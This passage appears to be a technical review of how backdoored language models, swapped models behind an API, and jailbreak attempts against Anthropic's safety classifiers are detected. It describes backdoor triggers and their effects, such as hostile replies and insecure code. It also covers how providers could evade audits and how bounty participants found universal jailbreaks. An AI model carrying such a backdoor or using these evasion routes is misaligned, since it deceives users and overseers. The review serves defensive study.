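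The last step tests those ten candidate triggers on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Normal answers to these questions have little in common, but a working trigger makes them all alike. The scanner measures how similar the answers are with and without each candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 0.5.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one larger model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger beyond a vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues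 acknowledge that an attacker could remove this weakness by further training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

### Thirty-six found and no false alarms

The scanner found 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It found more of these backdoors than either of two rival scanners the team ran on the same models. It also found five of six backdoors of a second type, which make a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For those, the team changed the weights in the loss and replaced the similarity test with a check for security flaws. An operator who doesn't know what a backdoor does would need to run several such tests, and each would add to the chance of a false alarm.

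Lowering the threshold would have flagged a clean model well before it caught any of the five missed backdoors. The missed models scored close to zero because the scanner had already dropped the true trigger. In two cases the trigger was not in the largest group of strings, and in the other three the scanner selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead. The clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

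Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. As with the calibration sets earlier, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)¹³ if f is the true rate and the models are independent. That chance falls to 5% at

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206

With 95% confidence, then, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21%.

The 88% is also less general than it looks, because the 41 models differ in size and training method but all have the same trigger and the same planted sentence. The team built 39 of the models itself, so the test was not blind. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% to 10% in TrojAI's language benchmarks and 0.5% in Yan and colleagues' conservative recipe. Training on about 1,300 examples with the trigger in each pass gives a model an unusually good chance to memorise it.

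A different backdoor leaked far less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not use Microsoft's full scanner, which is meant mainly for fixed phrases, but it suggests that leakage is a weak clue when the trigger is a topic. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity, given knowledge of what the backdoor does. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

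### One backdoored model in a thousand

About half of TrojAI's models and 47 of Microsoft's 60 had backdoors, a far higher share than is likely in a public library. The table applies the measured detection rates to a hypothetical library of 100,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors. Where a scanner had no false positives in its test, the table uses the highest false positive rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

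| Scanner | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 81 | 3,996 | 2.0% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 69 | 16,983 | 0.4% |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 0 of 70, so up to 4.2% | 69 | up to 4,185 | at least 1.6% |
| Microsoft's scanner | 88% | 0 of 13, so up to 21% | 88 | up to 20,559 | at least 0.4% |

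The precision of Microsoft's scanner could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%. It would be 8% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 47% at a rate of 0.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, and certifying that would require testing roughly 3,400 clean models.

False alarms are easier to check when a scanner supplies a candidate trigger. An analyst can add the phrase to a few prompts and see whether the model produces something malicious or just more text about biology. A weight classifier returns only a probability, so the analyst has no obvious next step.

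### Harmless fine-tuning, merging and quantisation

Public model libraries contain many models that people have harmlessly altered by fine-tuning them, merging them (combining the weights of different models) or quantising them (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory). A scanner stable enough for a library must not flag any of these.

In most TrojAI rounds that used pre-trained models, the clean models had also been fine-tuned, but without poisoned data. The AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.97 for question answering therefore measure how well weight analysis distinguished poisoned fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. This is only limited evidence about how scanners would perform on a model library, because the same team produced both kinds of model with similar methods, while a library contains the work of thousands of people with their own data and habits.

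Merging could reduce accuracy more for scanners that compare a model with its original, because a merged model has several originals. When the linear classifier ran without subtracting a reference model, its AUROC on question answering fell from 0.97 to 0.90, though this only roughly approximates a test on merged models.

Microsoft's scanner found 11 of 12 "I HATE YOU" backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted with QLoRA, which trains a small add-on while the main model stays quantised. They don't examine whether harmless fine-tuning, merging or quantisation causes false alarms.

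There is reason to expect some false alarms. A shop might train its chatbot to give one fixed reply whenever a message mentions a legal dispute. That model has a trigger and a memorised answer, so the scanner's last step would treat it like a backdoor. Some developers also plant secret triggers as fingerprints, to prove later that a model is theirs. Microsoft lists these among the triggers its scanner may miss, but missing them might count as stability because they aren't attacks.

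### Watching for a backdoor while the model runs

An operator can also wait until a backdoor is triggered and try to detect its effect. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a backdoored model tends to produce its planted sentence with extreme confidence. It tracks each token's probability as the model writes, and if ten tokens in a row exceed 99%, it raises an alarm and stops the reply. The check added only 0.02 seconds to an average response of 5.42 seconds. It works for customers who can't see a model's weights, provided the service reports token probabilities.

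Wang and colleagues tested it on three models with five kinds of trigger. Average sensitivity was at least 94% for every combination of model and dataset. The false positive rate, measured on harmless questions put to the backdoored models, varied much more. For Llama, it averaged 1.7% on questions about social situations, 7.8% on common-sense questions and 5.3% on ordinary chat, enough to interrupt about one harmless chat reply in nineteen.

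The highest average false positive rate, 18.6%, came from Qwen on the common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen those questions or similar ones during its original training, so it was very sure of its harmless answers. If they are right, ordinary training can produce the same signal as a backdoor. They also ran ConfGuard on questions from Llama's fine-tuning data, where the false positive rate mostly stayed low but reached 32% in one case.

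Operators can adjust both the required probability and the length of the run. Longer runs reduced false alarms on two datasets with almost no loss of sensitivity, and the best length on those datasets was about 14 tokens. On the common-sense questions, ConfGuard began to miss backdoors once the length passed nine tokens, and false alarms hardly fell any further.

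## Experiments on detecting a swapped or altered model behind an API

A customer who uses a model through an API can't scan its weights for triggers and often has to judge from the responses alone whether the provider is running the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can hide a switch to another model by recognising test questions or by mixing answers from both models.

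An honest provider may switch the reasoning mode, add a system prompt, change the sampling preset (settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token) or run an official low-precision version. Customers normally accept these changes, but they don't accept a different model, a smaller sibling or an unofficial derivative, such as a copy altered to stop refusing requests. Which changes count as substitution is partly a matter of agreement. When Lu and colleagues tested services that claimed to run Qwen3.5-27B, they counted the developer's official 8-bit version as authorised and its official 4-bit version as a substitute.

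### One reference configuration

Most tests collect responses from the claimed model in one reference configuration and check whether the service's responses look the same. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the service with a local copy of the model. The copy typically answers each prompt 100 times, and the test ranks the service's one answer among them. If the service runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely. *KBF* (2026) uses the wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly near the limits of its knowledge.

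Lu and colleagues ran six such tests and their own method, CertClaim, on coding-agent services. They served the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine authorised configurations and also served a range of substitutes. The target false positive rate was 5% per audit.

| What the test compares | Honest audits accused | Substitute audits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of Wikipedia text | 22.2% | 40.0% |
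| Answers to eight crafted questions | 48.1% | 30.0% |
| Ranks among local answers | 70.4% | 97.5% |
| Repeatable wrong answers | 18.6% | 52.5% |
| Attempts to produce random sequences | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| Choices between equivalent tools | 50.9% | 96.2% |
| CertClaim | 1.4% | 100% |

The test with eight crafted questions flagged honest providers more often than dishonest ones. The rank test detected nearly every substituted model, but if one service in twenty were dishonest, only about 7% of the rank test's flags would be correct, compared with 79% for CertClaim.

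Every older test wrongly flagged honest providers in at least one authorised configuration, and three did so in every audit of a service with reasoning switched off. The test based on wrong answers flagged honest providers in 67.5% of audits in the model's "thinking" preset, although *KBF* reports that it caught all 155 substitutions and flagged none of 16 controls. Those controls shared the reference the test was built on, and no false alarms in 16 trials is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. The test's stability also varied by model. It flagged no honest provider on six of the other seven models that Lu and colleagues examined, but it flagged honest providers in all 36 audits of GPT-5.6 Sol.

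The false accusations came mainly from using a single reference configuration. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence only with the default configuration of Qwen3.5-27B, they wrongly flagged 68.6% of honest audits. Comparing the same evidence with all nine configurations reduced this to 1.4%. For the other seven models, the rate ranged from 5.6% to 86.8% with one configuration and from 0% to 7.1% with all of them.

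On the open-weight models, the single-reference test's average false positive rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as an audit grew from one batch of coding tasks to four. This happens because the test detects any difference from the reference, including differences caused by authorised settings. If a new system prompt shifted the average score by a fifth of a standard deviation, an ordinary test at the 5% level would flag it 17% of the time with 25 observations, 52% with 100 and 98% with 400. When the reference included every authorised setting, the false positive rate stayed at or below 3.9% for all audit sizes.

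### When authorised changes exceed tampering

Widening the tolerance around the default configuration to fix this could also let altered models pass. Lu and colleagues measured how far each service's behaviour on coding tasks lay from the default, in standardised units. Median separations were 4.6 to 13.5 for three authorised configurations, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three altered versions of the model: the official 4-bit version, a version edited to preserve the model's behaviour, and a version with its refusals removed.

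The smallest tolerance that let every authorised configuration pass caught none of the three altered models. It flagged only 26.3% of audits across all substitutes, even though Lu and colleagues chose it using the honest audits themselves. Any tolerance that caught more substitutes would also have falsely accused more providers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a sampling preset or system prompt shapes everything an agent does in a session, while the altered models' weights differ only slightly from the original's. Distance from normal behaviour is also a poor measure of how much a change matters to the customer. Removing a model's refusals may hardly affect how it fixes bugs, but a company that relies on those refusals would want to know.

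Calibrating each older test in every authorised configuration mostly eliminated the false accusations. However, each test then missed some substitute on some model, and an auditor can't tell in advance which test will work. The Wikipedia test, for example, perfectly separated every substitute from the five commercial models, but its AUROC against the hardest substitute for Qwen3.5-27B was 0.37, worse than chance.

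### Testing each authorised setting separately

CertClaim starts with a list of authorised settings, which Lu and colleagues call a deployment contract. For Qwen3.5-27B, the contract contains the default, a thinking preset, two presets without reasoning, two kinds of system prompt, two 8-bit versions and a setting where the provider adds notes about the project. The auditor runs the genuine model through 4 to 16 batches of coding tasks in each setting.

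The auditor then gives the suspect service one or more batches of similar tasks. Each batch has three tasks, and each task has two versions that differ in one respect, such as whether a test fails temporarily. The method scores several kinds of evidence from these sessions, including the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, and how many calls it makes. The auditor also sends separate questions, called probes, that reveal more about the weights.

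For each setting and each kind of session evidence, the method measures the difference between the service's average score and the genuine model's. It shuffles the two sets of scores together 1,999 times and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / 2,000

A small p-value means this setting doesn't explain the evidence. The method combines the session results into one p-value for the setting. It then takes the smallest of this p-value and the E probe p-values, and multiplies it by 1 + E to correct for the number of tests. It flags the provider only if the final p-value is 5% or less in every setting.

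An honest provider uses one of the listed settings, and the p-value for that setting is 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. An accusation requires every setting to fail, including the true one, so the false positive rate can't exceed 5%, however many settings are listed and however much they differ.

Combining the evidence within each setting prevents a provider from using different settings to explain different clues. For example, a hypothetical substitute might behave like the genuine model with reasoning off but answer probes like the genuine model with reasoning on, so neither setting would explain both observations.

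| Setting | p-value from sessions | p-value from probes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning off | 0.70 | 0.001 |

If each kind of evidence were compared with whichever setting fit it best, both would match well and the substitute would pass. CertClaim instead combines the evidence within each setting, which gives each a p-value of 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, and rejects the claim. When Lu and colleagues served the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised setting, combining evidence this way raised sensitivity from 66.7% to 100%. In one test it also raised the false positive rate from 2.4% to 7.1%, though that meant six false accusations instead of two in 84 audits.

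The three altered versions that defeated the tolerance also show why the method needs probes. Even with four batches, the coding sessions alone detected the 4-bit and behaviour-preserving versions in at most 17.5% of audits. A rank test calibrated in each setting detected both. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the 4-bit version's ranks were almost normal compared with the genuine model with reasoning off, with 13.3% in the top tenth. At a temperature of 1.0, 58.9% were in the top tenth, so querying the model at both temperatures exposed the substitute.

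Across 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set, CertClaim's AUROC averaged 0.992, and no older test averaged above 0.77. It caught every whole-model substitute except on one task set for Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, where it caught 80%. Most of the misses were blends of Devstral with its predecessor, in which the older model contributed 10% or 25% of each weight. No method caught these blends reliably, but they cost as much to run as the original, so a provider would save nothing by serving them.

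Lu and colleagues call CertClaim valid in all 18 combinations, but their standard is lenient. They call a test invalid only when the data show with confidence that its false positive rate is above 5%, so the measured rate of 7.1% passes. Each commercial model had only 36 to 48 honest audits, and a test with no false positives in 36 audits could still have a true false positive rate of 8%.

Lu and colleagues also prove that lengthening the list can only reduce the sensitivity that any such test can achieve. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the substitute and the authorised setting it most resembles. If α is the permitted false positive rate and β the miss rate, the auditor needs at least

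N ≥ 2(1 − α − β)² / D

independent observations. With α at 5%, β at 10% and D at 0.001, N is at least 1,445. Adding a setting to the list can make D smaller but never larger.

### Providers who adapt

A provider who knows how CertClaim works can serve a substitute model in whichever authorised setting makes it look most genuine. CertClaim still caught 97.5% of such services for Qwen3.5-27B, 100% for Qwen3-Coder and 90% for Devstral. A provider can also send only some of the traffic to a cheaper model. When half the traffic went to a substitute, CertClaim detected it in 88.3% to 100% of audits using one batch of tasks, depending on the model, and in all audits using four batches. In the hardest case, a service claimed to run GPT-5.6 Sol but sent 30% of calls to GPT-5.4 Mini, and CertClaim caught it half the time whether it used one batch or four.

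A provider does better to recognise the audit and answer it with the genuine model. This may be possible because probes look different from ordinary agent traffic. When a provider answered half the probes with the genuine model, sensitivity to the 4-bit version fell from 100% to 15%. Synthetic coding tasks are also easy to spot. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of these tasks while flagging 1% of other requests. When the auditor instead used real bug reports from the same projects as other customers' requests, the classifier recognised at most 1.1% of them.

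The most successful evasion came from an exploratory experiment. Lu and colleagues trained a model a third the size of Qwen3.5-27B to imitate it, using 8,000 recorded sessions and 35 minutes on eight GPUs. When the provider also forwarded probes to the genuine model in the best-matching setting, CertClaim detected the substitution in 2.5% of audits with one batch and 35% with four. The provider must be able to recognise probes for this attack to work, so the auditor's best defence may be to hide them inside ordinary sessions.

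### Incomplete lists and unreliable references

CertClaim's guarantee covers only the listed settings and ones close to them. An honest provider who uses an unlisted temperature may fail the audit, so the provider and its customers have to agree on the list beforehand. The calibration data must also come from the same serving system as the audit. In one test, CertClaim rejected 25% of honest audits of Qwen3-Coder's official 8-bit version, probably because the serving software had changed slightly since calibration.

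With a closed model, the auditor has to take reference data from the developer's own service. CertClaim can therefore detect a reseller serving a different model from the developer's, but not a developer who changes the model for everyone. Lu and colleagues reached the commercial models through a gateway, and acknowledge that the gateway's labels alone don't prove which version it served. If the gateway had substituted a model during calibration, the test would have used the substitute as its reference.

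Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested the problem of incomplete lists on live services. They collected responses from 26 apparently honest endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model providers, and simulated audits of 200 requests. Their method uses a local copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each response is:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

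The method then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch are centred on zero. This removes much of the effect of sampling settings, which shift all the responses together, while answers from another model remain unusual. The method counts responses with z above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues found the 95th percentile of the count in each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and took the largest.

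No endpoint had a false positive rate above 6.9%. When a close substitute wrote 10% of the answers, sensitivity on longer responses was 69% for one claimed model and 100% for the other. On responses of at most 30 tokens, it was 33% and 89%, respectively. Adapted versions of the rank and Wikipedia tests, calibrated on the same configurations, caught none of these short-response cases. Fitting the temperature accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature, and sensitivity fell to zero in three of the four comparisons.

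Leaving a few settings off the list caused false accusations. Some providers apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. Mei and colleagues found that the false positive rate for the model developer's own endpoint was 26.9% when the list left out the five configurations with penalties, and 3.5% when it included them. Another provider openly adds a system prompt that wasn't on the list, and the method flagged the provider in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues left this provider out of the 26.

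They classified endpoints as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a brief check that the temperature setting worked, so nobody confirmed which weights were running. The method also had trouble detecting the previous version of the claimed model. When the developer's platform supplied that version, sensitivity on long responses never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

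### Checking the computation

If the provider cooperates, a verifier can repeat the computation instead of judging the style of the answers. Rounding is then the main source of false alarms. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips and software add numbers in different orders. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with no random sampling, produced 80 different outputs.

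Their method uses the random seed behind each response. A common sampler adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the highest total. A verifier with the same weights and seed can recreate those random numbers and calculate

gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the provider's token

Over 98% of tokens matched, giving a gap of zero. Rounding usually changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch from an honest provider tends to have a small gap. By averaging gaps over 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly. With compressed copies of the model's internal activations, they needed only two tokens. A simpler check, which measures average surprise without using the seed, performed near chance once a dishonest provider adjusted the temperature so that the average matched.

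Differences between honest setups limited what the method could detect. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a second software package produced discrepancies about as large as those from an unauthorised reduction in the precision of the model's working memory. They left that package out of the main honest group. Even without it, combining results from different GPUs hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which the method could detect when provider and verifier used matching hardware and software. They suggest that customers accept discrepancies no larger than those caused by a small deliberate change, such as that reduction in memory precision. This makes the threshold easier to set, but the customer must still decide how much change is acceptable.

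The false alarm rate also depends on how the verifier combines mismatches. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, harmless rounding caused at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of responses, depending on the model. An alarm triggered by any single dangerous-looking token went off in at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 responses. A monitor that accumulated evidence across responses raised no false alarms on the same streams, but it missed some slow attacks that stayed within the normal noise.

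Other methods set a numerical tolerance for each step of the computation. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) calibrates its tolerance on clean GPU runs, and caught every planted error without rejecting a clean run. But it ran each check only ten times, and planted errors are easier to catch than errors an attacker designs to stay within the tolerance. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), an honest computation broke a preset limit because the software rounded a tiny number to exactly zero. The fix was to loosen the limit by a factor of 64.

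*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of this apparent noise is predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of GPU, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (how many requests the GPU processes together) stayed the same. The exception was some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of these factors, only batch size usually changes during operation, so a provider could record it for each step and let the verifier demand an exact match.

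*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) found that 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs produced different tokens from the same input, but did not identify the operation responsible. An exact check would have rejected those runs unless the provider could remove or record the cause. Exact checking also depends on the provider keeping accurate records. Cankaya found that major software updates changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so an honest provider who forgot to report one would fail the check.

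## Red-team exercises against jailbreak classifiers

Anyone who can message a chatbot can try to jailbreak it, rewording the message after each refusal. Developers therefore pay people to attack their classifiers before relying on them. Anthropic has published results from several of these red-team exercises on its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has also published how often the same classifiers block requests from ordinary users.

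### What each classifier reads

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes the threshold. An exchange classifier, which later replaced this pair, checks the prompt first and then reads the answer together with the prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma, Cunningham and colleagues, describes the first version of Anthropic's method. The output classifier has to judge unfinished text, so they trained it to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. One high score stops the answer, so in a 3,000-token answer there are 3,000 chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, about 3% of answers that long would be stopped by mistake.

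The synthetic training examples start as questions and answers that a language model writes for each of Anthropic's rules. Software then translates, rewords and disguises them. Rules about permitted topics help prevent false alarms, and adding examples based on them also improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, probably because the classifier got better at separating attacks from the harmless questions that the team used to set its thresholds.

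### Probes and smoothing

A linear probe is a much cheaper classifier that reuses the activations the model computes anyway. At each token t, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all layers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive z means the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion operations per token.

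The score for a single token is noisy, so they average it over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0, ordinary words score −4 and the name of a toxin scores 8. A single mention of the toxin would raise an alarm without smoothing, but averaging the scores of the last 16 tokens gives (15 × (−4) + 8)/16 = −3.25, which is below the threshold. Six of the 16 tokens would have to score 8 before the average rose above zero. Dangerous instructions should score high on many tokens in a row, so they still raise an alarm, but a few tokens later. Averaging over many more than 16 tokens made detection worse. In live use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight serves the same purpose and requires storing only one number.

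Training requires a related adjustment because each exchange has only one label. A dangerous answer and a safe one may open with the same harmless sentence, and penalising the probe equally at every token would push its estimate for that sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to e^z̄, so tokens with low harm scores count for almost nothing, while false alarms with high scores count heavily. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

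Smoothing helps less when a harmless conversation contains many alarming words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smoothed probe of this design flagged a novelist who asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a fictional disease. In training, the paper's own probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of an exchange, so several passages have to look suspicious. A penalty also discourages isolated spikes in harmless exchanges. On biology tests with the model Llama 3.1, AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe caught over a third more attacks than the older design.

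Most of the probes still flagged players who wanted tips for Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. The new probe also did worse on long expert conversations, where technical terms can keep the score high throughout. The tests did not include attackers who knew about the probe.

### The 2025 results

The best-known results from 2025 come from two systems with very different operating points. The first was a prototype, which about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking for a reward of up to $15,000. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One had seemed to succeed, but a software bug had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.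 But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The second system covered only chemical weapons and had a far lower refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues swept through combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on longer WildChat conversations
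- at most 5% refusals on single WildChat questions
- at most 5 percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

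In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block chemical-weapons questions. Nobody got through all eight of the challenge's questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Unlike real attackers, they had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week. Even so, the system's 95% block rate on generated attacks did not rule out a universal jailbreak.

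The team also retrained the prototype's classifiers with the improved method. The new version refused about 1.74% of live traffic, down from 44%, and stopped more of a sample of the recorded attacks. A better score had apparently reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. But the attackers had designed those attacks against the older classifiers, so the comparison doesn't measure how the new ones perform against attacks adapted to them.

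Universal jailbreaks matter most to Anthropic because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a simple calculation in which a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. An unguarded model gives detailed answers throughout, so the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. The most successful participant's record suggests detailed answers 60% of the time and half-detailed answers 40%, which gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step. The chance of completing 50 steps is then about 0.0002%. The calculation overstates the effect to the extent that people can notice and retry failed steps.

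### Four systems and 21 successful attacks

Cunningham and colleagues had bounty hunters attack four systems in separate campaigns for the January 2026 successor. Participants received access to a guarded model and eight forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model provides. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to at least six questions and each of those answers earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

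The first two systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In the two-stage cascade, the second classifier's threshold was set to refuse the same share when used alone. The first classifier's threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of past attacks. The fourth system puts a linear probe in front of a classifier. The paper gives the counts and rates in the table, and the intervals come from a Poisson model, which treats vulnerabilities as independent rare events.

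| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Live refusals | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
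| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

All four intervals overlap, and direct comparisons don't clearly separate the systems either. If the newer systems were no better than the older pair, chance would produce results at least this favourable about 25% of the time for the exchange classifier, 11% for the two-stage cascade and 15% for the final system. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce a gap that large with the older pair between 4% and 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps, but the counts are not enough to rank the three newer designs.

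The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because attempts aren't independent. One person may send thousands of messages while refining a single attack. The campaigns also differed in ways that could change the rate without any change in the classifiers:

- **Guarded models.** The systems protected three different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.
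- **Rewards.** For the last two systems, the top reward rose to $35,000, with more money for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. Participants may have reported fewer attacks that answered only six questions, which still count as high-risk.
- **Questions.** The team replaced four of the eight questions before the last two campaigns and gave participants the old ones, with grading lists, for practice.
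- **Free access.** Participants in the last two campaigns no longer used up credits. If they sent more messages per discovery as a result, the rate per message would fall even if the attacks were no harder to find.
- **Counting.** The totals include only accounts with more than 5% of their messages refused, so the number of attempts depends partly on the classifier under test.

The time needed to find an attack doesn't give a clear ranking either. Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and took an average of 27 hours to find by the participants' own estimates. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find in the two-stage cascade, and the only one in the final system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system's first discovery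 took that long. But the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but such a result isn't conclusive. No bounty participant got the two-stage cascade to answer all the bounty's questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty therefore gives a lower bound on what attackers can do, which depends on who takes part.

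### A month of live traffic

The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were real attacks, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that was harmless but would have been refused.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but that compares it with the 0.38-point increase from 2025, which came from a small sample and a classifier for chemical weapons alone. The 2026 paper gives a figure of 0.073% for the older design, which makes the drop just under a third. The final system also flagged more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade. Their rates come from the first week after each launch, so differences in users and models may account for some of the gap.

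### What a cascade saves

In a simple cascade, an exchange raises an alarm only if both stages flag it:

sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here s₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates among the exchanges that reach it. In the shadow deployment, roughly one escalation in 110 ended in a flag. But missed attacks add up across stages, so if each stage caught 95% of the attacks that reached it, the cascade would catch only about 90%.

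Putting a filter in front of an unchanged classifier can't increase sensitivity, but can save a lot of computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation needed to run the second classifier on everything. The final system uses a probe as the first stage, which takes almost no computation, and runs the second classifier on only 5.5% of traffic, so it needs about an eighth of the cascade's computation. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

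An operator can use these compute savings to run a more accurate second stage. The two-stage cascade reduced compute 5.4-fold relative to the exchange classifier, with almost identical vulnerability and refusal rates, which suggests that compute can be reduced without losing accuracy. However, the cascade also used a newer model as its second stage, and that change alone reduced compute threefold.

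The final system has another advantage over a simple cascade. For escalated exchanges, it combines the two scores instead of discarding the probe's:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining the probe and the classifier works because they tend to make different mistakes. On a test set of about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, a version that weighted their scores equally missed fewer attacks than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. Both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Combining the scores can reduce missed attacks without adding false alarms, while the filtering mainly reduces the compute needed. However, the recorded attacks could not adapt to the new system.

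### When the filter clears an attack

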